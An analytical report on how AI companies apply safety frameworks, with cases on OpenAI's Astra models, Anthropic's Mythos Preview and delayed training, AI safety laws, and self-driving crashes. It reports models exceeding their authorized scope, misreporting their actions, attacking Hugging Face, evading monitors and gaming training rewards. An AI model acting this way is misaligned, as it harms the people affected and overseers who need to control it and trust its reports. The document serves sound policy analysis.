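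On 18 August, OpenAI said it would change the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together, which Constantin describes as a rewriting. The announced changes add duties, such as stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI released Astra under the existing standard. The timing still invites suspicion, because a model had just reached the top level and Anthropic had abolished a threshold in February that its own models were about to reach. Comparing the old and new texts would settle whether the suspicion is justified. The clause about halting development would be the most important one to compare, because a company with more Critical models on the way has the most to gain from removing it.

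OpenAI also disclosed a weakness that makes the third requirement hard to judge. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour, and that the model could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI argued that this happened mainly under artificial conditions and that Astra broke rules less often overall. The overview also reports that Astra respected security limits better than Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while Sol without its usual safeguards did so 56% of the time.

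This is a reasonable case for release, but a good record is less reassuring when the behaviour is harder to see, and OpenAI was relying on monitoring as its second safeguard. The framework doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so people could accept all of OpenAI's evidence and still disagree about whether the company had met its own standard.

### The cancelled successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human assistance, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026). In internal tests, the model had acted without the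 user's permission and failed to report accurately what it had done.

Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and the other measured whether it reported its actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

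Neither evaluation corresponds to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, because the thresholds are based on what a model can do and these evaluations tested how it behaved. The framework could still have influenced the decision indirectly. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had written that safeguards at that level must cover unauthorized actions by the model as well as misuse by people. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking, a greater tendency to exceed its permissions could mean that its safeguards were no longer sufficient. Jain's stated reasons don't establish whether OpenAI's reviewers argued this way, and those reasons would be enough to justify the decision without the framework.

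After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch. Its decision on GPT-6.1 applied that promise fairly directly.

This decision is the best evidence of the four that test results can stop a launch, because OpenAI had a model, a planned release month and a market for it. It is weaker evidence about how companies handle catastrophic risk. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to withhold the model. The choice is harder when a company's customers love a model and the danger falls on other people, as with biological weapons.

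Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before.

### Anthropic's August argument and its November delay

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic published a 186-page report on 14 August, while OpenAI was slowing down. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios saw this as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

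*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

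The pause probably overlapped with the August report, judging by these dates. The two are compatible, since a company can pause when no rule requires it, and since February the RSP had contained no general duty to pause. But they show how little one can learn from a framework's verdict about what a company is doing. "No pause required" concerned the safeguards and the rules, and was a poor guide to how worried Anthropic was.

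Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing far faster since roughly that summer.

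On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had responded by delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue.

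*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay on the reason for the training delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to protect its model weights better. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

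The delay affects one training run at one company while its competitors carry on, so it may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities across the industry. But Anthropic said its purpose was to better secure and align its next model, so the delay's value depends on how the company uses the time. Adler had made this point about the summer pauses, telling Nolan that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. Anthropic announced a higher standard, but outsiders could not judge in January whether the company had met it without knowing what the standard is.

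The 14-day wait looks like a response to the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which missed behaviour that appeared only in longer use. Two weeks gives rare problems more time to appear, if enough people use the model for other work in the meantime.

The pause on releases could cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it keeps a product from customers. But the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier so, like OpenAI in September, it announced its restraint when it had a new model to sell. Both decisions may have been sincere, but neither shows what the company would do if a rival were ahead and its own best model were months old.

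### The four decisions compared

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Limited release | Delay, then release with some abilities limited | Cancellation | Training delayed, and general releases of new models paused |
| Main dates | Internal use 24 February, limited release 7 April | Warning 7 August, release 3 September | Cancelled 28 September | Announced 30 November, to last until at least January |
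| Trigger | Great skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Possible Critical cyber ability, soon after other models attacked Hugging Face | Worse results than its predecessor on two tests | A decision to raise internal standards |
| Who decided | Research leaders on internal use, nobody named for the release | Nobody named | Nobody named, though the head of safety explained it | Nobody named, though the chief executive may extend it |
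| Stated reason | Attackers could use the same skills as defenders | Safeguards had to match the model's abilities | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Better security and alignment before training |
| Known cost | Up to $100 million in credits, and nine weeks before general release of a similar model | Delayed research and extra computing for monitoring | A launch planned for October | At least six weeks of training time |
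| Part played by the framework | Did not require the limit | Its threshold triggered extra safeguards | No threshold in the stated reason | No clause known to require it |

### Competing explanations

Recent incidents explain the August pauses best. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all taken unauthorized actions on real systems that summer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic responded by restricting what their models could reach during training and testing. Both companies pointed to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers never intended. That diagnosis gave them a reason to pause and repair the training environment, whatever a framework requires. But these incidents can't explain the decision about Mythos Preview, which came months earlier, and Amodei denied that an incident caused the November delay. The summer's events may still have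 affected how worried he was in November.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had exceptional hacking skills, so comparing their releases offers a rough test of the companies' frameworks. OpenAI had a written threshold for that danger and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic restricted its model more tightly and for longer. Nine weeks passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the first general release of a similar model, while OpenAI went from its first warning to release in under four weeks. A company evidently does not need a written threshold to hold back a model. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because Astra may have added less danger than Mythos Preview would have in April. By September, developers had had several more months to build cyber safeguards, and Anthropic had already made a model of the same class generally available.

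OpenAI's threshold may also have sped up its decision. Once the company had a named level and a phrase for adequate safeguards, it could declare the conditions met and launch. Anthropic had no set conditions to meet for cyber risk, so it could keep the limit in place for as long as it was worried. This is speculative, but a threshold may help end a delay as well as begin one.

Pressure from staff was unusually visible. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the signatories had asked for an industry-wide mechanism,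 and OpenAI had a more immediate reason to pause after its models attacked another company. The letter probably made it easier to call the pauses "pacing", a word OpenAI used in the title of its August announcement, and perhaps to take the further steps in November.

Staff departures are harder to connect with any of the decisions. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July. Even if it did, losing safety staff would normally make a company less likely to find a reason to stop. Leaders might slow down to keep their remaining staff, but nobody has published evidence that this happened here.

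Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. This gives them a motive to look responsible and a stronger one to avoid another embarrassing attack before the sale, but also a motive to show rapid growth. Nolan describes them as competing to seem attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. The offerings therefore explain the publicity around the decisions better than the decisions themselves. They might also explain why the delays were short, since delaying a future model by six weeks costs little current revenue. They are a weaker explanation for the limit on Mythos Preview, which lasted longer and involved a finished model.

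Political pressure grew during the year. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the news report *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials since before its limited release. In the summer, the government showed that it could cut off access to a model altogether, which gives companies that expect such an order a reason to restrict access themselves first.

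Politics is most visible in the November decision. Amodei's essay proposes five principles for AI legislation, including a requirement to pace the frontier, and presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary steps towards them. The delay therefore also demonstrates that a leading company can slow down and survive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but calls even the best practices Anthropic hopes its competitors will copy "still woefully inadequate". He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, or outside forces leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see.

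## Whether written commitments are kept, and who enforces them

When OpenAI released Astra, the company itself decided whether it had met its framework's conditions. Outsiders can rarely check such decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists. The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their written promises therefore comes from older, looser commitments they made to the White House.

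Fifteen companies made those eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the relevant staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

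The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight protection as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure is probably right, because with 11 companies at zero and none above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 21%.

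A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a security team has good reasons to keep its methods secret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them did so because they made no models that produce either. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, partly to answer that question.

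### Promises that change after publication

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, but companies can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments that companies added are also counted as changes.

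Zhu also checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed the changes. In the eight revisions that came with an account, 30% of the changes did not appear in it. For another 34%, the account mentioned the general subject without explaining what had changed. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions the difference.

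Weakenings were harder to find in these accounts than strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, the gap between formal procedure and practice, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Language models did much of the coding, and nobody besides Zhu independently checked it. When two other models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they classed 77–78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's coding of the same sample. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

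A company can weaken a promise before releasing a model and then comply fully with the weaker version. An auditor who checks only the current text would miss the change.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "public release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Google had promised in its White House commitments to publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. Critics argued that it broke this promise by leaving the model in use for three weeks without a report. Google replied that the March version was experimental, and that it had always planned to publish the card once the model was generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of also breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

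The case depends on what counts as a public release. The critics' interpretation is better, because people outside Google were already using the model and labeling it "experimental" did not make it safer for them. But the White House commitment set no deadline, so Google could say it had kept the promise, though later than its critics wanted.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an unstated condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. According to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

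Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

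OpenAI answered that the safeguards are required only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said the system card had clarified it. The company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in the model, and indirect tests had shown none. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone.

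When OpenAI was unsure about the model's hacking ability, it assumed the higher level, but when it was unsure about autonomy, it relied on indirect tests to conclude that extra safeguards were unnecessary. The tests may have justified that conclusion. Still, OpenAI decided what its rule meant in the launch documents for the model the rule covered, when it had the most to gain from a narrow reading. It could have avoided this problem by amending the framework beforehand.

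The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that models able to work on an attack for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. These were later models, so the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same, but it makes OpenAI's narrow reading harder to rely on for that model's successors.

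Some experts also thought the July models had reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. The dispute was over the phrase "of all severity levels", which describes the software flaws a Critical model must be able to exploit. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but acknowledged that the flaws they had exploited might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report after its review.

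### Mythos Preview and "publicly deploy"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP required the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deploy[ed]" a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model, but many launch partners had already been using it for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that their access was already a public deployment, which would make the discussion late.

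The best evidence for this is Anthropic's own system card, which cited the rule to explain why the company published the discussion in April, when the model was still available only to selected organizations. If giving the model to them triggered the rule, it is hard to see why giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies a few weeks earlier did not.

A commenter on the essay reasonably argued in Anthropic's defence that most readers would take "public deployment" to mean that the public can use the model, in which case the rule did not apply even in April. The passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier plan for a general release. Another commenter replied that Anthropic should not benefit from ambiguous promises, since it has a pattern of implying one thing and later claiming a narrower meaning.

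Anthropic had a second deadline, 30 days after "determining" that a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it had made that determination on 24 February, when wide internal use began, the discussion would have been due by 25 March, but the policy set no date for the determination. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", without settling whether the difference was significant. The essay says it is unclear whether Anthropic missed this deadline. The deadline was also nearly impossible to enforce as written, because Anthropic decided when the 30 days began.

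Publishing a few weeks late probably made little difference to anyone's safety. The essay's author mostly agrees, but thinks the delay matters because a company that struggles with a simple checklist may do worse with harder decisions.

### What the law adds

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law requires these companies to publish and follow a framework, and bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

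The law settles some of the ambiguities. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than when it deploys the model. Under this definition, Google could not have excused a late report merely by calling the release experimental. Anthropic's giving early partners access would also count as deployment, unless they had the model mainly to evaluate it.

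The definition does not settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because the disputed words are in OpenAI's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating such a document. OpenAI could argue that it described its compliance in good faith, but the good-faith exception covers only statements and does not obviously excuse failing to apply a required safeguard.

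California also has no routine way to find violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to follow its framework. An investigation could also bring publicity and expose internal documents, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

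The same amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model is now reportable only if someone dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

New York, Illinois and the European Union have related laws with further requirements:

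| Law | Main dates | What it adds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | A duty to follow the published framework, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and a regulator that can write detailed rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
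| Illinois SB 315 | In force January 2027, audits from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Under its Code of Practice, a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act is weaker than the version the legislature first passed. Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the penalties, originally $10 million and $30 million, were reduced. But New York's Department of Financial Services can now write rules for all large developers, so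 it could define a term such as "autonomy" instead of leaving each company to define it.

The Illinois audits will test whether companies follow their own standards. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's unpublished evidence about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project could not see. But an auditor who checks only compliance could not object that a standard was too weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors get deep, secure access to private information and also compare companies' practices with outside standards.

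Under the EU's Code, companies still judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable, but they must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Zhu notes that they must also send the office each update within five business days and explain how and why the framework changed. The office can therefore compare versions even when the public cannot.

There is little enforcement to judge so far. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* was still advising California on basic choices, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says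 it is not yet clear whether the federal government will challenge the three state laws.

### Federal review before release

The federal government also plays a role, though a much less visible one. By the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) direct access to their models for risk assessments. In August 2026, Axios reported that both companies had to go through a voluntary federal review, and that the government had not released its details.

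The centre is the obvious candidate to do the testing, but Axios did not identify the testers. Without the details, outsiders also cannot tell which dangers the review covers, what result would count as a failure, or what happens if a company ignores the findings. The word "voluntary" may be misleading, since the government had already shown with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it could order a company to suspend access to a model.

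It is not clear whether the review has changed a release. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials before limiting access to it, but the officials may not have asked for the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI attributed their restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra to their own safety concerns and did not cite a federal finding. The government could make the review's effect much clearer, without revealing its test questions, by publishing when each review began and ended and whether the testers asked for changes.

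### Evidence that enforcement changes decisions

The most convincing case would be one in which a company with a finished model and a launch date delayed the launch or added safeguards because a regulator or auditor found a violation. Internal plans from before the finding would show that the company had not already intended to do so.

Researchers can look for subtler effects in Illinois. If audits change companies' behavior, companies should start finding and fixing their own violations during 2027, before the first auditors arrive, and should clarify vague clauses well before a launch. Comparing the clauses that auditors will check with promises outside the audit would help separate the law's effect from a general improvement in safety work.

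The size of the penalty also matters. The three state laws rely mainly on fines, whereas California can suspend a robotaxi company's permit to drive. If a week's delay would cost a company $5 million in sales, a $1 million fine may not make it wait. The EU's larger fines are a better test of whether financial penalties alone can change a company's launch plans.

### Weaker promises

Companies have a reason to promise less once they can be fined for breaking a promise. SB 53 leaves them plenty of room to do so because it lists ten subjects a framework must address but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Johnston said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it.

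Companies can also change the plan, but SB 53 requires them to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this might let a company weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the justification several weeks later.

Zhu's figures do not show promises weakening faster since SB 53 took effect. In the three revisions before 2026 that came with an account, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to settle the question, and companies knew about the law before it took effect. Anthropic removed its general duty to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but gave other reasons.

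Companies may also divide their promises between a legal document and a voluntary one. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its RSP, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. A company could put modest promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones in the voluntary document. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to the compliance document without connecting the two in its account of the changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document, so readers can't check its list of what changed.

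A modest rule that an auditor can check may protect people better than an ambitious one that the company later abandons. Karnofsky found that unachievable security targets did little good at Anthropic. It is more dangerous for companies to reveal less than to promise less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another thought that penalties for false statements would still do good if the law made companies say enough.

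That condition seems right, and it is a reason to prefer rules that set a minimum for what frameworks contain, as the EU does and New York's regulator could. Zhu also proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most RSP revisions, but not of version 3.0, the largest revision.

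## Self-driving cars: launch decisions with an accident record

Self-driving cars are a useful test of the three views, partly because California can take a self-driving car company off the road, while it can fine an AI laboratory up to $1 million for breaking the state's AI safety law. Self-driving failures also cause visible physical harm, and investigators have examined company records after the worst crashes. Each mile adds to a record of how the cars perform, whereas an AI laboratory may never learn whether its model helped someone plan an attack.

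But a company that removes the human driver for the first time still can't know how often its cars will kill someone.

### The miles needed for proof

In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, RAND, a research organization, examined how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The 3/*n* rule for clean tests of AI models also applies to miles driven. Dividing 3 by the human death rate shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

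Similar arithmetic gives the distances for other claims, all at 95% confidence.

| What a company wants to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than humans' (77 per 100 million miles), after no injuries | 3.9 million |
| Death rate no higher than humans', after no deaths | 275 million |
| Death rate no higher than humans', after one death | 435 million |
| The death rate itself to within 20%, if it is close to humans' | 8.8 billion |

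When RAND published its report, no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million miles. A company could get enough evidence about deaths only by putting many more cars on the road before it knew how safe they were. It can measure the injury rate much sooner, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, but a car with a low injury rate could still have rare failures that kill people.

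The 275-million-mile figure is only a rough guide. The national death rate includes rural roads and bad weather, so a robotaxi that stays on city streets in fair weather needs a different benchmark. Companies also keep changing the software, and miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash and the decisions that led to it. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the best public record of how a self-driving company weakened its own safety protections.

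The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore failed to predict her path, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. It registered an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and was due to slow gradually. It hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

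Uber had a reason for each of its main choices. It delayed emergency braking because false alarms could have caused violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and the Volvo's might interfere with each other. In September and October 2017, it went from two operators per car to one, which it called an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The second operator had mostly logged unusual events, and a new tablet made that job simple enough for the driver. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car.

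The NTSB attributes these choices to Uber's self-driving division and does not name the managers who made them. The division had no formal safety plan, no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job as an extra duty. Each choice made safety depend more on the lone operator, but it was no one's main job to consider the choices together.

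Uber also had evidence that operators were unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely checked the in-car camera recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. This is a clear case of decoupling, because Uber had a written rule and the means to enforce it but seldom enforced it.

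The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a serious crash, the true rate could still have been one serious crash in every 17,000 trips.

Uber's changes after the crash show that it had safer options beforehand. It moved its radar to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, brought back the second operator, and stopped delaying the brakes. It found no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. Choosing these options earlier would have meant slower testing with fewer cars, and Uber had wanted more cars.

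Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When the crash happened, the state had no process for examining safety plans before companies tested on public roads, and it still had none when NTSB reported in November 2019. NTSB cited the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Three months later it had permits for a service in Phoenix and was pursuing one in Austin. It also explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM told investors that Cruise's goal was to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety setting the limit on growth.

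On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side collision instead of staying put, so it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided the first impact either. But an alert human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by keeping a safety driver instead of prioritizing driverless operation, or by requiring a remote worker's approval before a car moved after hitting a pedestrian.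 A safety driver in every car would have undermined Cruise's business. Remote approval would have disrupted it much less, so cost is a weaker defense for not requiring it.

Cruise's handling of the regulators was a separate failure. According to a review that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for Cruise and GM (Cruise, 2024), the company's leaders knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees also knew before staff briefed regulators and city officials that day. The staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

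The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. They interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers and no regulators, so that conclusion mostly reflects the company's side.

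Information also travelled slowly within Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the day GM reported its quarterly results (Fortune, 2024). The DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the impact. Cruise then replaced its senior managers and cut staff, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

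The decision to expand has had much less scrutiny than the failure to disclose. Quinn Emanuel's assignment excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, and Exponent's excluded the company's wider safety systems and culture. The review therefore contains a good deal about how Cruise's leaders behaved in a crisis, but little about how they had decided that the cars were ready to operate without drivers.

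### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published much more about how it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes the twelve criteria the company applies to each candidate version of its driving system.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
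| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive, sober driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
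| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
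| Risk management | Whether staff deal in time with every risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | New dangers in daily operation, which can lead Waymo to suspend the service |

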